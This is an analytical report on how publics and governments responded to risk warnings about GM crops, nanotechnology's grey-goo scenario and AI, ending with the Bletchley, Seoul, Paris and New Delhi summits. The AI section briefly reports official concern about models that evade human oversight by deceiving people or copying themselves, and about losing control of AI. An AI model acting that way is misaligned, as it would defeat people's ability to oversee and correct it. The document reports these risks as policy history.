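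The prime minister, Tony Blair, continued to support field trials and accused the media of whipping up hysteria. He conceded only in February 2000 that there were legitimate grounds for concern. Three large supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their shelves by July 1999, after a flood of calls from customers, and most of the others followed. Gaskell (2000) writes in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* that the supermarkets acted mainly to protect their competitive position. But people in Gaskell's discussion groups took the withdrawal as proof that they had been eating something unsafe for years.

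Policy changed even faster in France. In June 1996 France was the only member state willing to vote for an insect-resistant maize called Bt176. The Commission authorised it that December anyway. The French government then refused to let farmers grow it, the next government allowed it, and in September 1998 France's highest administrative court suspended the permission. In June 1999 France and four other countries declared they would block new approvals of GM products. The European Union had already approved none since April 1998, and the halt lasted until 2004. Marris and colleagues argue that the French state's contradictory decisions did much to trigger the public alarm. French nuclear policy, by contrast, had stayed consistent through years of local protest.

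European surveys from these years show that support for GM food fell more than opposition grew. Gaskell divided respondents into supporters, supporters who saw some risk, and opponents, and left out everyone whose answers did not fit one of these patterns. Among the rest, the share of opponents rose from 39 percent in 1996 to 53 percent in 1999, when the British figure was also 53 percent. But the people left out made up about half of each sample. Among everyone interviewed, the share of opponents rose only from 20 to 24 percent, while the combined share of the two groups of supporters fell from 32 to 21 percent.

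### The "GM Nation?" debate

In the summer of 2003 the British government paid for "GM Nation?", a national debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops. A board independent of ministers ran it (Hansard, 2003). The Open University estimates that there were between 400 and 700 local meetings. Organisers gave out booklets and a video that most meetings ignored. People returned about 37,000 feedback forms, on paper or through the website.

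The board reported widespread mistrust of the government and the companies involved, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*. More than half of the participants opposed GM crops, according to a BBC report that the campaign group GMWatch reposted.

These participants had volunteered, and they made up fewer than one in a thousand British adults. People who give up an evening to discuss GM crops are likely to have strong views already, so the researchers who evaluated the debate commissioned a survey by the polling company MORI as soon as it ended. It found that 36 percent of people opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). Some of the gap between the survey and the debate's feedback forms may come from the questions, since a person can dislike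 GM crops in British fields without objecting to GM food. Even so, the forms were a poor guide to how common opposition was.

The organisers had foreseen the problem and also recruited ten small discussion groups, excluding anyone with much prior knowledge of the dispute or involvement in it. Each group met at the start of the debate and again at the end, and members became more sceptical as they learned more. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had eventually accepted recombinant DNA research, but it was deciding about sealed laboratories, while the British groups were discussing food and open fields. They were also meeting seven years after the admission about BSE. Ten groups are too few to show how the whole country would have reacted to the same information.

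In March 2004 the British government rejected a general ban on GM crops and approved one GM maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it within weeks, and British farmers did not take up GM crops in the years that followed.

### Was ignorance the cause?

Many scientists and officials thought that people opposed GM food because they did not understand it, and that teaching them the facts would change their minds. Social scientists call this the "deficit model". Its supporters often cited a 1999 European survey that asked whether it was true or false that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. Some promoters of the crops claimed that 70 percent of Europeans believed this, but only 35 percent did. Another 35 percent answered correctly, and 30 percent said they did not know.

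PABE tested the deficit model in 55 focus groups, held between September 1998 and October 1999 with 432 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Each country had eleven groups, including groups of churchgoers, parents of young children, unemployed people and people with a scientific education. The researchers tried to exclude anyone who worked in farming or biotechnology.

Participants knew little about genetics and readily said so, but few of their worries depended on misunderstanding it. They asked who needed these crops, who would profit, whether inspectors could stand up to large companies, and who would pay if something went wrong. They based their answers on what they knew of how institutions had behaved before. BSE came up constantly, alongside pesticides, polluted water and nuclear power. Officials tended to regard BSE as a disaster that had destroyed an earlier trust,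 while participants regarded it as typical and expected the same institutions to repeat their mistakes.

They assumed that nobody could foresee every effect of a new technology and did not demand risk-free food, but they distrusted officials who denied the uncertainty. This suggests that the phrase "it is safe" could itself make people suspicious if they had heard it about beef.

PABE's strongest evidence is that participants' arguments hardly varied. People in Spain, where newspapers had covered GM crops little, reasoned much as people in Britain did, and British groups made similar points before and after the press campaign of 1999. Participants with a scientific education understood gene technology no better than the others and had much the same concerns. These findings count against blaming the press for public concern, and against the simplest version of the deficit model.

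Focus groups cannot show how many people hold a view. The PABE teams also shared a discussion plan and theoretical outlook, which may have made their findings more alike. People do not always know why they distrust something, so BSE may have caused their unease about GM food or given them a good argument for unease they already felt.

Surveys support part of the PABE account. *Public wary of 'safe' technology* (Hawkes, 2001) reported in March 2001 that 46 percent of British respondents thought the government had something to hide when it offered reassurance about vaccines, mobile phones or GM food. Gaskell adds that many European governments both regulated biotechnology and promoted it as industrial policy, and that this led people to doubt the regulators' impartiality. But official support did not always coincide with public hostility. German opinion became more favourable relative to opinion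 in other European countries between 1996 and 1999, while the German government was increasing its help for the industry.

Perceived usefulness mattered as well as trust. Europeans who rejected GM food mostly welcomed medicines made with GM bacteria, such as insulin, even when they saw some risk in them. The first GM crops helped farmers and seed companies, but shoppers saw no benefit to themselves. Among the seven applications of biotechnology in Gaskell's survey, people saw those they considered less useful as riskier, as the affect heuristic would predict. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) disputed the common view that people opposed GM food because they misjudged the risk.

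Information can still change minds. At a televised American debate on GM food in 2014, the share of the audience in favour rose from 32 to 60 percent in 100 minutes, while the share against went from 30 to 31 percent. The speakers apparently won over undecided people and very few opponents, so the deficit model seems to fit people without a settled view best. However, people who attend a debate may be unusually open to argument.

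### Why Americans objected less

The American government avoided a legislative fight over GM crops. Its Coordinated Framework of 1986 divided oversight of them among agencies that already regulated food, farming and pesticides, under laws Congress had passed for other purposes. In May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced that the government would treat GM crops like conventionally bred ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies decide whether to consult it before selling most new GM foods, and did not require a label.

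IATP's *The Politics of Genetically Engineered Foods*, a critical account, argues that relying on existing laws left little room for public discussion. A lawsuit later revealed internal memos in which some FDA staff had disputed the claim that genetic engineering and ordinary breeding carried the same risks. A federal judge upheld the policy in 2000. By 2001, over half of the American soya crop was genetically modified, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology.

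*Worlds apart* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) compared interviews with about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries in 1996 with an American survey from 1997. Americans trusted their regulators more and supported GM food more, yet knew less of the textbook science, the reverse of what the deficit model predicts (results summarised in the Irish Times, *Americans are `more positive' about GM foods than Europeans*). Press coverage does not explain the gap either. Between 1984 and 1996 European newspapers were generally more positive about food biotechnology than the Washington Post, though they also wrote about it more often.

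Gaskell thought BSE was probably one reason for European distrust. But the European interviews took place some months after the British announcement, so they don't measure how much Europeans had trusted regulators before it. Other scandals had damaged confidence too, including hospitals in several countries giving patients HIV-contaminated blood. West Germans were arguing fiercely about biotechnology in the late 1980s, when few people outside Britain had heard of BSE.

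From the 1960s, American standards for health and the environment were usually stricter than European ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*. After Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962, the FDA approved new medicines years later than regulators in Germany and Britain did. American regulators may therefore have been drawing on a reputation for caution when they allowed GM food onto the market with little scrutiny.

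Opposition was low in the United States, but most Americans seem to have been indifferent to GM food, or unaware of it, more than they were reassured by the official view. In a 2016 Annenberg survey, after Americans had been eating GM food for twenty years, only 22 percent agreed that scientists had found no risks to human health from eating it, and 48 percent disagreed. Congress passed a law requiring labels the same year. Despite low opposition at home, American officials who promoted nanotechnology in the 2000s studied the European reaction to GM food as a warning.

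### State support and public wariness in China

China approved commercial planting of GM cotton in 1997 and invested heavily in GM research. Its leaders wanted to feed a fifth of the world's people without depending on foreign seed, and President Xi Jinping urged scientists to "boldly research and innovate" in the field. The government required labels on GM products from 2002, and the agriculture ministry repeatedly told the public that approved GM food was safe.

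Public support seems to have fallen over the same period. Several surveys in the table come from a list compiled in *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food* (Cui and Shoemaker, 2018). The 2007–08 and 2010 surveys come from *Attitudes in China about Crops and Foods Developed by Biotechnology*.

| Survey year | Respondents | Support GM food | Oppose GM food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, five provinces | 1,005 | 57% | 11% |
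| 2007–08 | 1,416 | 22% | 26% |
| 2010 | 1,759 | 18% | 32% |
| 2013, 15 provinces | 952 | 26% | 27% |
| 2016, all provinces | 2,063 | 12% | 41% |

The samples and questions differed, so the table cannot show exactly how far support fell. The surveys of 2007–08 and 2010 are easier to compare because they used the same question. Besides "support" and "do not support", respondents could choose to follow the government's recommendations. The share choosing that answer fell from 28 to 15 percent in about two years, a larger change than in either support or opposition.

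A food scandal in between may help explain this. In 2008 Chinese parents learned that milk producers had added melamine, an industrial chemical, to infant formula, which made about 300,000 babies ill. In 2012 the public also learned that researchers had fed GM rice to children in Hunan province without properly informing their parents. *From Mind to Mouth* reports that the share of Chinese people who considered GM food safe fell from 35 percent in 2002 to 13 percent in 2012, but attributes the fall to a film by the television host Cui Yongyuan, who opposed the crops. According to *Are Chinese Netizens Willing to Speak Out*, Cui's public quarrel with the science writer Fang Zhouzi, who defended GM crops, began only in 2013. That was too late to explain the drop, though the quarrel may have hardened opinion later.

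The 2016 survey by Cui and Shoemaker is the most detailed of these, though it did not use a random national sample. Kai Cui, who taught short courses on investment and finance, gave questionnaires to 2,200 attendees between May and October, and 2,063 completed them properly. Respondents came from every province in mainland China, but 73 percent had at least a college degree, a far higher share than in the population. Of the respondents, 11.9 percent supported GM food, 41.4 percent opposed it and 46.7 percent were neutral, while 46.8 percent supported GM medicines.

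Opposition was higher among graduates than among people who left education after high school. Yet people who said they understood GM technology were somewhat more likely to support it. The correlation was only about 0.2, so claimed knowledge accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in support. Many people were guessing about the facts, and only 1.2 percent could identify cotton and papaya as the GM crops that Chinese farmers were allowed to grow. In addition, 13.8 percent agreed that the technology might be American bioterrorism and that patriots should oppose it.

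Cui and Shoemaker also asked about the ministry's statement that nobody had found substantiated evidence of harm in twenty years of growing GM crops. In response, 11.7 percent called the statement authoritative, 10.9 percent said the ministry was hiding the truth, and 77.4 percent chose the option that a lack of evidence now does not rule out evidence later. Cui and Shoemaker conclude that the public does not see the government as a credible source on the subject. That conclusion is too strong, because a person could choose the third option while fully believing the statement.

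*The Chinese public's awareness and attitudes toward genetically modified foods* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) supports the link with trust more directly. In this survey of 1,730 consumers, farmers, journalists and local officials, conducted in 2015 and 2016, those who lacked confidence in the government were less willing to accept GM food. About 40 percent accepted food with a GM label, compared with the 12 percent who "supported" GM food in Cui and Shoemaker's survey. Many Chinese people evidently tolerated GM food without favouring it, and about 60 percent did not know that they were already buying it.

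Despite this wariness, the government began pilot planting of GM maize and soya in 2021 and licensed 26 companies to produce the seed at the end of 2023. The agriculture ministry continued to tell the public that approved crops were as safe as ordinary ones. Chinese people have been very optimistic about AI, so their doubts about GM food do not reflect a general suspicion of technologies that the state promotes.

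### A backlash without the feared harm

Officials who defended GM crops have so far been right about food safety. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market posed different health risks from conventionally bred crops. The European Commission had reached a similar view in 2010, after more than 130 research projects. These conclusions apply to approved crops and do not show that every possible genetic change would be safe, so regulators assess new crops one at a time.

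The effects on farmland were more mixed. British field trials that ended in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape than in conventional fields, because farmers could kill the weeds more thoroughly. Fields of GM maize had more of both than conventional fields. In several countries, weeds have since become resistant to the weedkiller used on GM crops, and some insects have become resistant to the insecticidal protein in GM maize or cotton. PABE participants who knew almost no genetics had asked how long it would take pests to adapt. Marris and colleagues note that experts left some of the questions lay people raised out of their early assessments and considered them only after the controversy began.

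European shoppers who avoided GM food in 1999 had less evidence than the academies later reviewed. They had also recently seen officials sincerely believe that the risk from BSE was remote and turn out to be wrong. Their caution was understandable, but the agriculture ministry's record on BSE was not evidence about the biology of soya, and distrust gave people no way to tell a good assurance from a poor one. European opinion has softened only slowly. Trust in national governments on GM crops rose between 2005 and 2010, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*. But *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* reports that 60 percent of Europeans were reluctant about GM food in 2019, compared with as many as 86 percent twenty years earlier.

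## Nanotechnology and the US National Nanotechnology Initiative

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, which is measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. When the US government made it a national priority in 2000, a well-known book had already described how tiny machines might copy themselves until they had consumed all life on Earth. Nanotechnology is the closest historical parallel to AI catastrophic risk because the sponsors of a state programme had to decide how to respond to an extinction scenario. They rejected the scenario, partly on scientific grounds and partly because they feared losing public support. They also prepared for a backlash, which did not happen.

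### Assemblers and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imagined "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build objects by positioning reactive molecules precisely. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) lists the benefits Drexler expected, including manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality and the settlement of the solar system. But Drexler also warned that replicating assemblers, along with thinking machines, "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

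An assembler that can build almost anything can build another assembler. Drexler gave the example of a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would become 2^36, or about 69 billion. In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, provided they never ran short of energy or raw material. "Grey goo" became the popular name for replicators that escape and multiply by feeding on living things. The arithmetic shows how fast the process could go, but not whether anyone could build a machine able to find its own fuel and materials outdoors.

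Drexler thought assemblers were inevitable, and argued that because they could be abused, the United States and its allies had to research them vigorously. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued instead that scientists should give up the most dangerous research. He wrote in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. Two years later, Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, about a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines, brought the idea that nanotechnology could threaten humans to a much larger readership.

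### The official version of nanotechnology

President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in January 2000, three months before Joy's essay. In his speech he quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who had asked in 1959 what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, notes that Feynman's lecture had little immediate impact and that others claimed its importance only in retrospect. Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" widely known, but some popular histories left him out, which Jones, a physicist who had taken part in these debates, considers a serious mistake.

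The publicity still drew on the larger vision. The launch brochure was titled "Shaping the world atom by atom". The NNI's promoters promised the "next industrial revolution" and compared its effects to those of running water, electricity and antibiotics (Mody, 2008, *The larger world of nano*). In November 2003 one congressman told the House that the country was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The New Atlantis, in an editorial that sided with Drexler, argued that politicians were paying for his vision, not for the stain-resistant trousers already on sale. That is hard to prove, but officials did repeat much of what Drexler's book promised and left out the dangers it described.

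### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, was the most prominent critic of assemblers. He had campaigned for years for a national nanotechnology programme. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he gave two reasons why assemblers could not work. A machine that controls a chemical reaction has to manage all the atoms around the new bond, which would take many tiny "fingers". The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would stay bonded to the finger that carried it.

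Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would handle whole reactive molecules, whose atoms already hold each other in place, and bring them together in the right position. Enzymes, which speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He argued that a machine that worked without water would need chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that his design contained no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices in a desktop factory would bring molecules together, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules apart until the right moment.

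Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, because many atoms have to move along a particular path at once. Guiding them takes something very like an enzyme. He expected the list of reactions Drexler could rely on to be "very, very short".

The exchange between Smalley and Drexler gives good reason to think that assemblers would be very hard to build, but it does not show that they are impossible. Smalley's first argument attacked a design that Drexler had not proposed, and his claim that enzymes work only in water was too strong, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some also work in organic solvents. But Drexler had calculations and no working device, and it was up to him to show that the necessary reactions existed.

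Grey goo would require more than a working assembler. Drexler told Smalley that his factories would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", and a machine that gets its parts from a conveyor cannot build copies of itself from material it finds in nature. Critics therefore had better grounds for dismissing accidental runaway replication than for dismissing molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for the whole project. Smalley's public statements did not separate the two, or address deliberate misuse, which would remain a danger if the factories ever worked.

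### Scientific and political reasons for rejecting Drexler

Smalley's scientific doubts seem to have been sincere. Drexler's book had fascinated him in 1991, and he credited it with starting his own work in nanotechnology. His later objections were specific claims about chemistry that an opponent could answer.

According to Baum, Smalley also believed that speculation about dangers threatened public support. Drexler quoted him as calling the warnings a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" that should not scare people away, and as adding that "NNI should go forward". In his last letter to Drexler, Smalley described reading 30 essays by Houston school students. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. The fear of nanobots might have been a good reason to correct Drexler if he was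 wrong, but it was not evidence that he was.

Other scientists' rejection of assemblers was weaker evidence than it seemed because, according to Jones, few people had examined Drexler's technical work in detail. Congress came close to ordering such an examination when a version of the 2003 nanotechnology bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final act instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already knew worked, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as soap molecules do in a bubble.

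The New Atlantis reports that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, admitted to a journalist that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president ridiculed talk of a "devious cabal". The writers quoted in Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly*, who called the new provision "a farce", had at first assumed that politicians had confused two similar terms. The official's admission makes lobbying the more likely explanation, though it doesn't prove that the group's request caused the removal.

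The change of wording did less damage than Drexler's supporters feared, because the National Research Council still considered molecular manufacturing in the study, which it published in 2006. The council found self-assembly feasible for simple devices but noted that errors become more likely as complexity grows, according to Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what the systems Drexler proposed would achieve, and it recommended experiments. This was much more cautious than Smalley's assurance to the public that there would be "no such monster".

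The 2003 act also required research on nanotechnology's effects on society. Mody writes that this requirement was meant largely to help scientists counteract Joy's essay and Crichton's novel. At that point, the government had not yet measured public fear of nanotechnology.

### Fear of a public fear

Many promoters of nanotechnology expected the public to reject it as Europeans had rejected genetically modified crops. Arie Rip, a Dutch philosopher of science and technology, examined this belief in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). Rip uses "folk theory" to mean a generalisation that people act on without having checked it systematically. Vicki Colvin, a nanotechnology researcher, had told Congress in 2003 that modified crops had followed a "wow-to-yuck" path from enthusiasm to disgust. Rip objected that genetic engineering had had critics from the start, as *Nanophobia-phobia?*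 (2006) explains.

Rip found that nanotechnology insiders thought the public was far more afraid of the technology than surveys showed, and called the insiders' anxiety "nanophobia-phobia". Many insiders expected a film of *Prey* to cause a major backlash, according to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*. In 1982 studies, Rip had found that chemists similarly overestimated how much the public disliked chemistry.

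Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie conducted the first representative national telephone survey on nanotechnology in 2004, with 1,536 American adults. Flagg (2005), in *Nanotechnology and the Public*, reports that about 40 percent expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, and another 40 percent expected them to be equal. After hearing a definition, 83 percent were hopeful and 74 percent were not worried. The interviewers also asked which of five risks was most important to avoid. Loss of privacy came first with 32 percent and an arms race second with 24 percent, while 19 percent chose breathing in nanoparticles. The uncontrollable spread of nano-robots came last, so at most about 13 percent chose it.

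Two other surveys came closer to asking about catastrophe. In a 2001 web survey of 3,909 volunteers, fewer than one in ten agreed with a statement that was almost exactly Joy's claim, that technologies including nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. In a 2004 telephone survey of 706 adults, 16 percent agreed that nanotechnology "may lead to" an uncontrollable spread of tiny self-replicating robots. That would represent tens of millions of Americans, but the people who agreed were not necessarily worried.

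Even *Prey* seems to have frightened few people. Only 8 percent of Cobb and Macoubrie's respondents had read or discussed it. Flagg reports that these respondents did not differ significantly from the others in how they weighed risks against benefits, while Mody reports that they had more positive views of nanotechnology and somewhat less trust in business leaders. Readers of techno-thrillers may like technology more than other people do, so neither result shows how the book affected its readers.

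These surveys support Rip's claim that the public had little fear of nanotechnology at the time. They are weaker evidence against many promoters' worry that people would turn against it once they learned more.

### Where scientists worried more

For *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007), Scheufele, Corley and colleagues asked the public and experts identically worded questions. They interviewed 1,015 American adults by telephone and received mailed responses from 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers. They drew the experts from a list of about 1,000 highly cited US authors, which they compiled from a database of more than 90,000 publications. Like the AI researchers surveyed today, these experts knew the technology well but also had careers that depended on it.

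Both groups considered seven possible harms. The table gives Mody's figures, plus approximate figures for robots, which come from the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009).

| Possible harm | Public | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 30% |
| Loss of US jobs | 38% | 6% |
| Arms race | 33% | 15% |
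| New health problems | 20% | 30% |
| Self-replicating robots | about 10% | about 5% |

Scientists were also more worried than the public about pollution. In earlier disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified food, experts had usually seen less risk than the public did. Scheufele and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the fact that scientists, regulators and campaigners were debating the safety of nanoparticles with little press coverage. In November 2006 an environmental group asked the government to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles as pesticides. With little public notice, Amazon and another retailer responded by deleting the word "nanotechnology" from their descriptions of such products.

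The scientists' concern about health deserves some weight because it went against their professional interest. It did not prove that the materials were harmful, and Mody judged in 2008 that the toxicology data were still ambiguous. That same year, however, researchers found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation when injected into mice.

Precautions were uneven. In a survey of 82 laboratories and manufacturers that handled nanomaterials, 35 reported no special risks, 25 described some, and 12 did not know or lacked information. Those that believed there were special risks were more likely to monitor the workplace and have special waste procedures. The NNI claimed to have spent $68 million on environmental, health and safety research in 2006, but the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that this overstated the amount by $55 million and missed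 another $8 million of relevant work, which leaves about $21 million. The evidence of complacency is therefore stronger for nanoparticles, which were already in products, than for grey goo.

### What balanced information did

In early surveys, the few people who knew about nanotechnology viewed it most favourably. Some researchers concluded that support would grow as people learned more. The abstract of *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) calls this the "familiarity hypothesis". *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008), the working paper for that article, describes an experiment that tested the hypothesis.

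In December 2006 the researchers surveyed about 1,850 members of a national online panel. About 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on benefits, such as better medical treatment, and one on risks, such as harm from inhaling nanomaterials and invisible spying devices. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, where higher scores meant greater benefits relative to risks. Because the researchers compared separate groups, nobody could change an earlier answer to seem open-minded.

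The information made almost no difference to the average, which was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it. But its effect depended on people's values. The researchers had measured whether respondents preferred hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or communal responsibility. With the information, the average rose from 2.65 to 2.81 among those who favoured both hierarchy and individualism, and fell from 2.73 to 2.57 among those who favoured equality and community. The gap between the two groups was 0.08 points without the information and 0.24 with it.

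Braman and colleagues also found a likely reason familiarity and support went together. In the group that read only the definition, 81 percent of people who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and nuclear power, which learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have caused. People with individualistic values were probably both more interested in new technology and less inclined to see danger in it.

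The shifts were small, and only about 350 people received the extra information. Other evidence better supports the familiarity hypothesis. In Macoubrie's 2005 focus groups, the share expecting benefits to exceed risks rose from 16 to 41 percent after participants read several pages about nanotechnology and its regulation. However, those participants answered before and after reading, so some may have wanted to show that they had learned something. Braman and colleagues provide good evidence that balanced information does not reassure everyone. They did not mention runaway replicators, so their experiment cannot show how people would react to a warning of extinction.

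### Neither disaster nor backlash

Companies put nanomaterials into sunscreens, tennis rackets and clothing, and no disaster followed. The campaign group ETC called for a moratorium, and activists in France disrupted a series of public meetings in 2009 and 2010, but protest in the United States never approached the British revolt against genetically modified food. Some social scientists had expected the 2006 recall of Magic Nano, a German cleaning spray, to start a crisis of confidence, but it did not. The Congressional Research Service (2012), which advises Congress, still listed maintaining public confidence in nanotechnology's safety as a policy challenge. The summary of its report *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) no longer mentioned this challenge.

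Public engagement probably did not cause the national calm about nanotechnology. Government-funded centres ran citizens' schools, science cafés and museum events, and in Louisiana more than 300 students helped to build a model nanotube three storeys high. But these events reached a tiny part of the population, and Americans were already hopeful in 2004, before many of the events began. Participants in engagement projects also tended to become more concerned as they learned about specific products. They stayed enthusiastic about the science but doubted that regulators would catch hazards or that research served the public more than business. Engagement may, however, have made scientists and officials more careful.

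Nobody has built the feared self-replicating assembler, which is enough to explain why there was no grey goo. This explains less about public opinion, because British shoppers rejected genetically modified food without any proven harm from it, and Americans were already calm about nanotechnology when nobody could be sure how fast it would develop.

Lack of public attention best explains why there was no backlash. Almost seven years after Clinton's speech, 53 percent of the people Braman and colleagues surveyed had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology, and 28 percent had heard just a little. About half of press articles did not mention its effects on society, and among those that did, positive accounts outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund, which could have led a campaign against it, were cautiously optimistic. The public can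 start paying attention suddenly, as it did with genetically modified soya in Britain, but Americans had no recent food scandal like BSE to make them suspicious of nanotechnology.

The field's sponsors may have helped keep catastrophe out of the news by distancing nanotechnology from Drexler, though no study separates this effect from the general lack of interest. Most Americans were therefore probably indifferent to grey goo, while many experts had scientific reasons to doubt it. Drexler had warned Smalley that trying to calm the public with "false claims of impossibility" would fail and risk a destructive backlash. No backlash came, but there was also no accident or working assembler to test Smalley's reassurance.

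## AI in Britain and the international AI summits

The sponsors of nanotechnology tried to keep talk of extinction away from their programme. In 2023 the British government, by contrast, invited other governments to discuss how AI might cause a catastrophe. Little more than a year later, it was promoting AI mainly as a source of economic growth. Concern about AI among the British nevertheless rose when the official message changed.

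### The Bletchley summit

The warnings of 2023 came first from researchers and company leaders. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, replied that he wanted people "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". In a speech that October, Sunak gave the warning and the reassurance together, unlike the ministers who had defended British beef. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet.

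On 1 and 2 November 2023, Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities". The governments then recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. This harm could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control", and the UK government listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as the areas of greatest concern. A comment posted with *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* gave the wording a B+ but noted that it never mentions AI takeover or human extinction.

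Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, building on a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year. The institute would test new models before and after release. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* describes an original remit that ran from social harms such as bias to the loss of human control over AI. Companies gave the institute access to their models voluntarily. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also promotes the use of AI. This is a milder form of the double mandate that troubled nuclear agencies, since the institute was not a regulator and could not license or block a model.

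### From safety to opportunity

The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, as Parker (2025) notes in *Great (public) expectations*. But the new government's first big announcement on AI was about growth. On 13 January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, with 50 recommendations on computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. The technology investor Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. It recommended continued support for the AI Safety Institute, but also that regulators report each year on how they had helped AI-driven innovation and growth.

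The third international summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, made a similar shift. France called it the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He added that safety concerns would not be abandoned but that focus mattered, and he criticised European regulation at length. He did not argue that the catastrophes discussed at Bletchley were unlikely.

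The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address hard questions of national security, so its refusal is poor evidence that it had stopped taking severe risks seriously.

### The wording of the summit texts

The summit texts became more specific about catastrophic risk before dropping the subject. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers described two severe dangers: models that could help a terrorist group obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Sixteen companies also promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

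In the Paris statement, about 60 countries praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety. Their priorities were wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and international cooperation, and the danger they named most directly was to "information integrity". India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. They wanted the benefits of AI to reach all of humanity, and described secure and trustworthy AI as a foundation for public trust and economic gain. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text repeats Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm.

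The choice of hosts and guests partly explains the change in wording. Many of the countries that joined later had no company near the frontier and were more worried about being left out. The summits had also begun to double as trade fairs. Governments changed the wording without any finding that the risk had shrunk. At Bletchley, they had commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, published less than two weeks before the Paris summit, still treated loss of control as a possibility on which experts disagreed. But that report was long and technical, and the short statements that leaders signed and newspapers quoted no longer mentioned severe risk.

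### The AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

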